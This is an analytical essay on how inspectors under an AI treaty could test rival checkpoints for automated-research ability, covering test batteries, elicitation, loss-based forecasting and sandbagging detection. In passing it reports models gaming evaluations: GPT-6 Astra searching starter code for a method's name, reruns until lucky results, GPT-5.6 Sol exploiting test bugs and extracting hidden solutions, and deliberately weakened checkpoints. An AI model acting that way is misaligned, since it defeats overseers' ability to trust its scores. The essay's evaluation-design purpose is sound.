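A test based on a published discovery works only until models are trained on data that includes it. Epoch's researchers needed a method that the models had never seen, and SDPO met that condition for Sol and Fable 5. By the time they had finished writing up the results, developers had released models trained on more recent data. GPT-6 Astra then got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't credit, and it searched the starting code for the method's name. Unpublished research is an inspector's best source of fresh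 problems, but giving these problems to a rival's model reveals what the inspector's own scientists are working on. The secure enclaves described earlier would help, if both sides trust them.

If the test program inside an enclave releases only scores, the inspector can't see whether a model searched for "SDPO" or reran an experiment until it got a good result by chance. Epoch's researchers found both behaviors by reading transcripts. In TasteVal, a separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and flagged suspected cheating for people to confirm. One possible solution is for governments to agree on a similar auditor and run it inside the enclave, though they would have to decide what to do when it flags something that no person may read.

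Long tasks cost more. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests from real model development, lists sample tasks that need 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per run. At TasteVal's price of $2.50 an hour, a run costs about $14,500 to $52,000, and each task needs more than one run because results vary. These sums would strain a university but are trivial beside the cost of a frontier training run. Time and expertise are scarcer than money. The Kirgis study took six days per question before grading began, and each grader needed deep knowledge of that exact question. A developer could finish another stage of training while the inspector waits for the reviews.

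### A sample battery

The battery below uses new, secret tasks modeled on the published studies. Computing and model use would cost about $150,000 in total, a rough estimate based on the prices and budgets in those studies. Paying experts to set the human standard would add perhaps $350,000, but inspectors could reuse that standard for as long as the tasks stay secret.

| Test and purpose | Human comparison | Rough cost | What a high score would mean | What a low score would mean |
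|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering:** seven problems in the style of RE-Bench, six runs each, to test coding and running experiments | Specialists with eight hours on the same machines | $10,000 | The model can do most of the hands-on work. Expect this of any leading model, including one built for sale. | The model is weak, or the tester hasn't brought out its ability, or the developer has weakened it. |
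| **Choosing experiments:** eight tasks in the style of TasteVal, six runs each | Best of about three experts per task | $14,000 | The developer's chips go further when the model directs the experiments. | People still need to plan the experiments. |
| **Working without a score:** four of those tasks with the scoring rule hidden, six runs each | Experts who also can't see the rule | $7,000 | The model can define progress for itself, as frontier research requires. | The model depends on people to set its targets. |
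| **Inventing a method:** three recent discoveries that the model hasn't seen, three runs each, plus one run each with the answer supplied | The gain that the human inventors achieved | $100,000 | If the transcripts show no sign of memory, this is strong evidence that the model can advance the field. | Three discoveries are too few to rule out invention. Failure with the answer supplied points to poor execution. |
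| **Open research:** five unpublished questions, six days each | The original authors' work, with those authors as graders | $20,000, plus several days per grader | The model can take a project from question to finding, which comes closest to replacing a researcher. | People still have to decide when to change course. |
| **Judging research:** about 100 pairs of proposals | Agreement among experienced researchers, 77% in TASTE | Under $1,000 | The model could sort good ideas from bad in large numbers, which would make up for a low rate of invention. | People have to filter what the model produces. |

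A refusal should count as missing data rather than as a failure. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the TasteVal tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn left that task out of the scores.

The inspector should start with the engineering problems, since they are cheap and take about a day. If a post-trained checkpoint from a very large run does badly on them, something is probably wrong with the test setup or the checkpoint. The inspector should find out which before spending $100,000 to test it on hidden discoveries.

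## Drawing out a checkpoint's full ability from outside the company

If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model, using prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. If S(e) is a checkpoint's score under elicitation method e, the checkpoint's full ability is the highest S(e) among all the methods its owner could use. A tester tries only some of those methods, so the measured score is a lower bound on full ability. The difference between the two is called the elicitation gap.

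The maximum also rises over time. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a model with public weights, which could become far more dangerous as other people invent better post-training or scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) therefore aims to estimate the ability a model would have after a plausible amount of further post-training, rather than testing the model as it comes. An inspector should do the same, since a developer building an automated researcher will keep improving its tools after the inspector leaves.

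Cheating can push a score above the model's real ability, so a score is a lower bound on ability only after someone has removed the successes that came from cheating. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or extracted hidden solutions. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

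### From a chat window to the weights

Anyone with a chat window can try better prompts. Telling a model to reason step by step used to help a lot, but the gain has shrunk. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), that instruction raised GPT-5's score on 1,317 math problems from 94.0% to 96.4%, and a more elaborate prompt gave no improvement.

Testers need an API to use tools and scaffolds, so that their own software can send requests to the model and carry out its commands. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files, under three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures instead of left out. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only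 6 points. Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. No scaffold was best for every model, so an inspector can't settle on one in advance.

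Models can now write scaffolds for other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 (out of 1) with a scaffold it had built for itself. Scaffolds built by stronger models raised its score more, by 0.31 on one platform. A developer with a strong unreleased model could therefore build better scaffolds than any inspector could. But some of the gain came from exploiting regularities in the benchmark, and that part would not carry over to real research.

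Repeated attempts use the same API but cost more money. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Letting six models resubmit their answers added between 6 and 17 points on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they were told whether each answer was right. Such feedback can be reasonable to include when testing a model as an automated researcher, because a researcher can often check whether a change to a training script speeds up the run.

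Longer thinking means letting the model use more tokens on each task. When the same researchers raised the budget on FrontierMath, which contains very hard math problems, from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, which contains software problems, nearly doubling the usual 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The FrontierMath gain was measured on 12 problems and varied widely between models. Still, newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed budget may understate each new generation's ability by more than the last.

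McFadyen and colleagues also measure whether a score is still rising when the budget B runs out:

g = [S(B) − S(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and values below 1 are treated as weak growth. If a checkpoint scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, g is about 10. The inspector should then either raise the budget or report that 43% is well below the checkpoint's limit. All ten models that took the institute's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

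Fine-tuning a checkpoint on the task requires its weights, or a service in which the developer trains a copy to the tester's instructions. The tester trains the checkpoint on solved examples that resemble the test questions but don't include them. In *The Elicitation Game*, this worked better than any other method at recovering abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. However, fine-tuning may teach the model something new rather than reveal what it could already do. For a treaty, this matters little if the training took few resources, since the developer could do the same the following week. It matters more if the tester needed a huge set of expert examples that the developer doesn't have.

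Testers can overfit their elicitation methods to the test tasks. Under METR's guidelines, they therefore refine their methods on one set of tasks and take the reported score from another. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for the institute's researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot, prevent test answers from leaking into the tuning, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. It describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", so two competent teams could follow the protocol and still reach different scores.

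### How large the gap has been

The best-known early estimates come from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Because improvements on different benchmarks are hard to compare, they converted each one into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score once it has a new tool. If a model without the tool would have needed compute C′ to reach that score, then

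compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so on those questions the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

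These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. They rest on other people's published results, and each gain applies to one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to improve performance on all tasks. Current assistants also have step-by-step reasoning and tool use built in, so a tester can't count those gains again.

Recent comparisons on a single model are more useful to an inspector. Starace cites one by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation, a gain of about 29 points that is close to Starace's own 28. For a leading model on long tasks, a careless tester could plausibly miss 10 to 30 points. The gap can also be close to zero, as in the SWE-Bench Pro result, and an inspector can't know beforehand which case applies. The inspector also can't add up the gains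 from separate studies, because a better scaffold and a larger budget often help the model solve the same tasks.

An inspector could run a released model through the same setup as a reference and report how far the checkpoint is ahead of it. Starace describes a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking of the systems stable. The developer's own previous release would be the best reference, because Starace found that models from different companies respond differently to the same scaffold.

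### Why a base model needs more work

A base model only continues text, so it may answer a request to repair a training script with more requests of the same kind. The tester can put a few solved examples before the request so that the model copies the pattern, but this works poorly for a task that takes hours and hundreds of tool calls.

Davidson and colleagues show how much of a base model's ability can go unseen. They examined InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for teaching a model to follow instructions, which used about 0.3% of the original training compute. It improved instruction following more than a 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language tasks. The base model already had the underlying knowledge, and a little training made it usable.

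A base model's low score on research tasks is therefore very weak evidence of what the finished model will do. Inspectors could apply a standard post-training recipe, agreed in advance, to every base model they receive. That would give a better lower bound on the finished model's ability, but still one that is far too low, because no inspection team could repeat a company's reinforcement learning in a few weeks. Inspectors can run the full test only on a checkpoint that the developer has post-trained.

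### One checkpoint under three kinds of access

In a hypothetical example, a checkpoint takes a test of 100 research-engineering tasks, 30 of them easy, 40 medium and 30 hard. With chat access, the tester pastes in each task and gets one answer, which the model writes without running any code. With an API, the tester adds a scaffold and allows three attempts, telling the model after each one whether it succeeded. With the weights, the tester fine-tunes the checkpoint and then tests it the same way as with the API.

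| Access | Success per attempt: easy | Middling | Hard | Attempts | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 5% | 0% | 1 | 20 |
| API | 80% | 20% | 1% | 3 | 50 |
| Weights | 90% | 40% | 5% | 3 | 66 |

In the API row, for instance, the middling tasks contribute 40 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 19.5 points. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but real attempts often fail for the same reason, so retries would help somewhat less. Retries add 18 points with the API in this calculation, while McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of 14 points on software problems.

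The weights before fine-tuning are the same in all three rows. A tester with chat access would report that the model completes one task in five, while a tester with the weights would report two-thirds. Most of the difference comes from the middling tasks, because retries and fine-tuning help most on tasks the model already completes sometimes. A new checkpoint at the frontier probably has many such tasks.

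### What outside testers get today

Companies already let outsiders test models before release, usually for a week or two. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published figures with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. In the table, CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body.

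| Tester | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| METR | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 weeks |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | a one-week window |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days |
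| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | a one-week window |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such testing, and none of these cases lasted that long. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

The version tested matters as well as the time. Anthropic gave the UK institute two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. If the institute had received only the older checkpoint, it would have published a weaker result under the same model name.

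METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) lists the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), the model's raw reasoning traces and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The traces, which are the model's written working, help a tester see whether it failed because the task was too hard or because it misread the instructions. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Neither METR's list nor NIST's announcement mentions a copy of the weights or a right to fine-tune.

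### The American framework

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for testing before release. Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Thirty days contain about 21 business days, so a developer that allowed the full period would just meet the European guideline. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft had asked for up to 90 days before public release, but companies argued that this would slow their products.

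The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the administration used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models out of public access. Officials finalized the tests in August but did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how results would be reported (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

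This framework would do little to detect an automated research program. Its classified tests measure hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models the framework covers. The 30 days also count back from a planned release date, which a company would not have for a model it meant to keep in-house.

### What inspecting a rival would require

All these arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill. When METR tests a model through an API, the model runs on machines the developer controls. A hostile developer could read the questions, substitute a weaker model or reduce the computing power used for each answer. The enclaves and hash checks described earlier are meant to prevent this. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work adds that even if those measures work, AI capabilities in 2026 are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

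Inspectors of a rival's checkpoint would need the weights on a cluster both sides trust, the reasoning traces, and a version that doesn't refuse the tasks. They would also need the right to fine-tune copies they later delete, enough chips to raise the token budget until scores stop rising, and a testing period the developer can't shorten by announcing a launch. Twenty business days seems a sensible minimum, because the open research questions in the sample battery take six days each before grading begins.

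The developer's know-how is harder to obtain by treaty. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two models, and a company's own staff have months of practice with theirs. OpenAI helped METR by supplying its setup guide, but a developer that wanted a low score would supply a bad one. Inspectors could demand the scaffold that employees actually use and check its hash against the copy on the company's servers. They could then run the tests with both that scaffold and their own, and keep the higher score. A poor scaffold from the developer would waste the inspectors' time but couldn't lower the result. This approach would reveal more about the company, including its scaffold and how its model responds to fine-tuning, which a competitor would like to know.

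### Who would do the inspecting

Elicitation takes the skills that AI companies pay the most for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written for the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years of service, so it already loses experienced inspectors.

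Fifty engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, much less than developing one leading model. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because anyone good enough for the job could also work for an AI company, and an inspector who left to join one would arrive knowing a competitor's model. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, bilateral agreements used inspectors from the parties themselves 95% of the time. If the United States and China did the same, each could borrow engineers from its own AI companies, but the other side would have good reason to treat them as spies.

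An inspector's independence also depends on who controls access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. METR disclosed that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. An inspectorate whose findings could trigger sanctions or sabotage couldn't let the inspected party approve its reports, although it could let the party check them for trade secrets under rules set in advance.

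Outside testers also rely on the company's employees to tell them which version is strongest and how to run it. Employees who are unsure what they may disclose will tell them less. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by naming the staff who must answer inspectors' questions, listing what they may disclose, and forbidding the company to punish them for disclosing it.

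## Predicting the finished model from intermediate checkpoints

By the time a model is ready for the full battery of evaluations, the developer's staff may already be using it for research. To act sooner, the inspector has to forecast the finished model's abilities from unfinished checkpoints. During pretraining, these forecasts work well for the model's skill at predicting text but much less well for its ability to do research, because developers add much of that ability after pretraining.

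### Pretraining loss

A base model reads text as a series of tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining loss measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that really came next. For a held-out text (one kept out of training) with N tokens to predict, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token after seeing everything before it. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because people don't write predictably enough.

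Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, and the model gives "really" a probability of 25%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%, the loss is (1.39 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or 1.46. If more training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 20%, the loss falls to 1.23. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is why researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 1.46 means a perplexity of 4.3, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

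Loss is the most suitable test for a base model. The model doesn't have to follow instructions or use tools, so the inspector needs no scaffold and hardly any skill at elicitation. The choice of text matters, though, because a model has very low loss on text it has memorized. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which its staff call "a very good held out" in the notes *GPT 4.5* because they know it isn't public. An inspector couldn't use the developer's private code, because the developer could train on it. Text written after the developer committed to the checkpoint's hash would be safer.

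Models also divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. An inspector can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

### Why loss falls smoothly and task scores may not

As a developer spends more computing power C on a fixed recipe, the loss usually follows a curve of this form:

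L(C) = E + A / C^α

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α depend on the recipe. Suppose E is 0.60, α is 0.1, and the loss is 0.90 when the developer has used a tenth of the planned computing power. The reducible part of the loss is then 0.30. Ten times as much computing power multiplies that part by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, so the finished base model should have a loss of about 0.84. In practice, the inspector would need at least three checkpoints to estimate the three constants, and more to see how well the curve fits.

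The loss curve is smooth mainly because loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. A model learns different patterns at different times, and thousands of small improvements add up to a steady decline. Loss also reflects partial progress. It falls when the probability of the right token rises from 1% to 2%, even though the model would still almost always give the wrong answer.

A task score often gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose a research task has 50 steps and the model must get all of them right. With 90% reliability at each step, it finishes the task 0.5% of the time. With 95% it finishes 8% of the time, and with 99% about 61%. An inspector who tested only the whole task would see scores near zero for most of the run and then a sudden jump.

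On short tasks, loss predicts performance quite well. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, by Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, studied intermediate checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Perplexity strongly predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size, and was a better guide to behavior than size or training compute. But a multiple-choice question takes one step, so this result supports forecasts of a model's knowledge far more than forecasts of its ability to do week-long research.

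An intermediate checkpoint can also understate how good the model would be if training ended around that point. Engineers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which noticeably reduces the loss, and a checkpoint saved before then lacks that improvement. The inspector can allow for this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with a falling learning rate and evaluating the copy.

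### OpenAI's published curve

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should adopt log-perplexity to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

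Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one. The steeper line is fitted to less than a year of models, so a forecast that extends it far is fragile.

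The forecast also depends on what caused the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of delayed research, and OpenAI then had spare computing power to scale up quickly. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but it could continue or get steeper if AI systems are starting to speed up pretraining research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. The backlog seems enough to explain the data so far, but that doesn't rule out some contribution from AI.

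Part of the change could be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published graph may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the graph's shape, but the researcher Toby Ord is more concerned about them.

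Even a perfect measurement of a model's loss doesn't show which abilities the model has. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. So an inspector can forecast that the finished base model will reach a loss of 0.70 and still not know whether that is enough to automate research.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

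Anthropic replied to OpenAI with its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning completely, and Kaplan illustrates this by comparing loss with a capability index.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It treats every model as having a single underlying ability c and every benchmark as having a difficulty d and a steepness s, and models the expected score as

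score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

Fitting c, d and s to the known scores makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the index.

The table shows Kaplan's examples as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, next to the scores Epoch AI calculated. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

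| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

The three Sonnets gained ten AECI points with almost no change in loss. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Epoch's 90% intervals support this ranking, with o3 at 145 to 149 and GPT-4.5 at 135 to 139. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the Claude and GPT curves can be compared, not the losses themselves.

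OpenAI's models show an even larger gap. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. On Epoch's scale, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153. Even a perfect measurement of GPT-4's base model in 2023 would not have shown an inspector that a base model with about the same loss could support an agent that scores 27 points higher.

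### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan chose examples that make the point well, so a measurement across many models is useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on text from after the models' training data ended, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation of this form:

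ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly rise in the index among models with equally good base models, estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half that pace (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have remained if base models had stopped getting better. The equation explains 90% of the variation in the index, so an inspector could use a version of it to forecast the finished model's score from the base model's loss and an expected completion date.

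Ivanov got much the same result when measuring perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This weakens the objection that recent models look better on OpenAI's curve because developers now train them on more code, although the evidence comes from different companies' models.

Ivanov doubts that the 52% will carry over to closed frontier models, especially if developers had to stop improving pretraining and put all their effort into post-training. Using models from a single company also changes the estimate more than other choices do. The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over those 18 months, including longer thinking at test time, so the 52% doesn't measure post-training alone. The share also differs between periods. It was close to 100% for OpenAI from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but in 2026 base models have improved quickly too. An inspector who applied 52% to a particular rival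 would be using an average from one group of developers during one period.

### What an early checkpoint reveals about purpose

Pretraining gives a model broad ability, and most of the skills of a research agent come later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a possible reason. Late in pretraining, each token the model predicts provides about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model may write a million tokens before it gets a success or failure signal, which provides at most 1 bit. The essay's hypothesis is that training on so little information can make a model excellent at the tasks a developer trains it on but doesn't improve it much on other tasks.

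Some evidence fits this. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. An index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems, showed no such acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have sped up there because developers haven't aimed reinforcement learning at that kind of work. An overall ECI score can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in math and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

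If developers choose which skills to deepen in post-training, that choice is better evidence of what they want the model for than the base model's capabilities are. A company building a customer-service assistant and a company building an automated researcher might both want the same base model, with the lowest loss they could afford. An inspector who tests that model learns how strong either product could be, but very little about which one the company intends to build, and the company may not have decided yet.

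Existing rules have a similar weakness. Caputo (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025) warned that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that AI would become more capable through more pretraining. While that was true, regulators could use a run's computing power and data to predict roughly what it would produce. Loss fell quickly during 2026, which has made pretraining more informative about a model's general strength again, but a base model still reveals no more about its intended use than it did before.

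### Training a checkpoint early to forecast a skill

An inspector can try to predict when a skill will appear by fine-tuning models that do not yet show it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models that could not beat random guessing on a task, using varying numbers of solved examples. Models given more examples began to score above chance earlier in their development. The researchers could then fit a curve to this relationship and extend it to almost no examples to estimate when a model would start to succeed without fine-tuning.

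In some cases, researchers correctly predicted whether a skill would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much computing power. At best, this would let an inspector forecast the end of pretraining from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through. Thousands of solved examples exist for the tasks they tested, such as grade-school math and multiple-choice questions, but not for six-day research projects. The method might work on short pieces of research, such as predicting which of two experiments will give the better result, but these parts reveal the least about whether a model can work alone.

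Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) later extended forecasting to reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise during training. On held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, scores followed an S-shaped curve that eventually leveled off. A curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted scores for the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

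A forecast made during the stage of training in which research skills develop is more useful to a treaty inspector than one made during pretraining. With several checkpoints from the start of that stage, the inspector could estimate how capable the finished model will be if the developer follows its declared recipe. The forecast no longer applies if the developer adds new kinds of tasks or another stage of training. An agreement could therefore require developers to declare planned stages in advance and report any change, so that the inspector knows when to redo the forecast.

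### Noise between neighboring checkpoints

Scores also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to progress. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 50% will often score anywhere from 40% to 60% on 100 independent tasks. The model's weights also shift a little with each batch of training data, so two checkpoints saved a day apart may solve different tasks without either being better overall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different datasets and compared them by benchmark scores because comparing their losses would have been unfair. This made the results noisier, so they repeated training with different random seeds.

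There is little public evidence for frontier models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) looked at a METR chart of Anthropic's models and inferred from matching dates that two pairs of data points were different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. The scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 AECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate. If this guess is right, the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in many index scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Opus 5, for example, runs from 159 to 165.

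Averaging scores across checkpoints makes a trend easier to detect. Suppose a model's true score rises by 1 point between one checkpoint and the next, and random variation has a standard deviation of 3 points for each checkpoint. The measured difference between two neighbors is then 1 point on average with a standard deviation of 4.2, which is too noisy to be useful. If the inspector tests ten checkpoints in a row and compares the average of the last five with the average of the first five, the expected difference is 5 points with a standard deviation of 1.9. Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that averaging over checkpoints also made real benchmark comparisons more reliable. Averaging reduces only noise that differs from one checkpoint to the next, so it would not correct a flawed test or poor scaffold that biased all ten scores in the same direction.

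Testing ten checkpoints on the full battery would cost around $1.5 million at the rates estimated earlier and take months of graders' time. The inspector could instead measure loss at every checkpoint, run the cheap engineering problems on groups of neighboring checkpoints during post-training, and save the open research questions for the end of each stage. The inspector should record each forecast with a range before the next checkpoint arrives. If that checkpoint scores far below the range, the forecast may have been poor, the training recipe may have changed, or the developer may have weakened the model before handing it over.

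## Detecting checkpoints weakened for inspection

AI companies usually want their models to score well, so testers have mostly watched for inflated results, such as Llama 4 Maverick's ranking on LMArena. A treaty that placed obligations on models above a certain level of research ability would reverse this incentive, because a developer whose model scored just below that level could keep training without restrictions and without alarming its rivals. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes the same incentive under domestic regulation, where a company could avoid limits on releasing a model by understating its ability.

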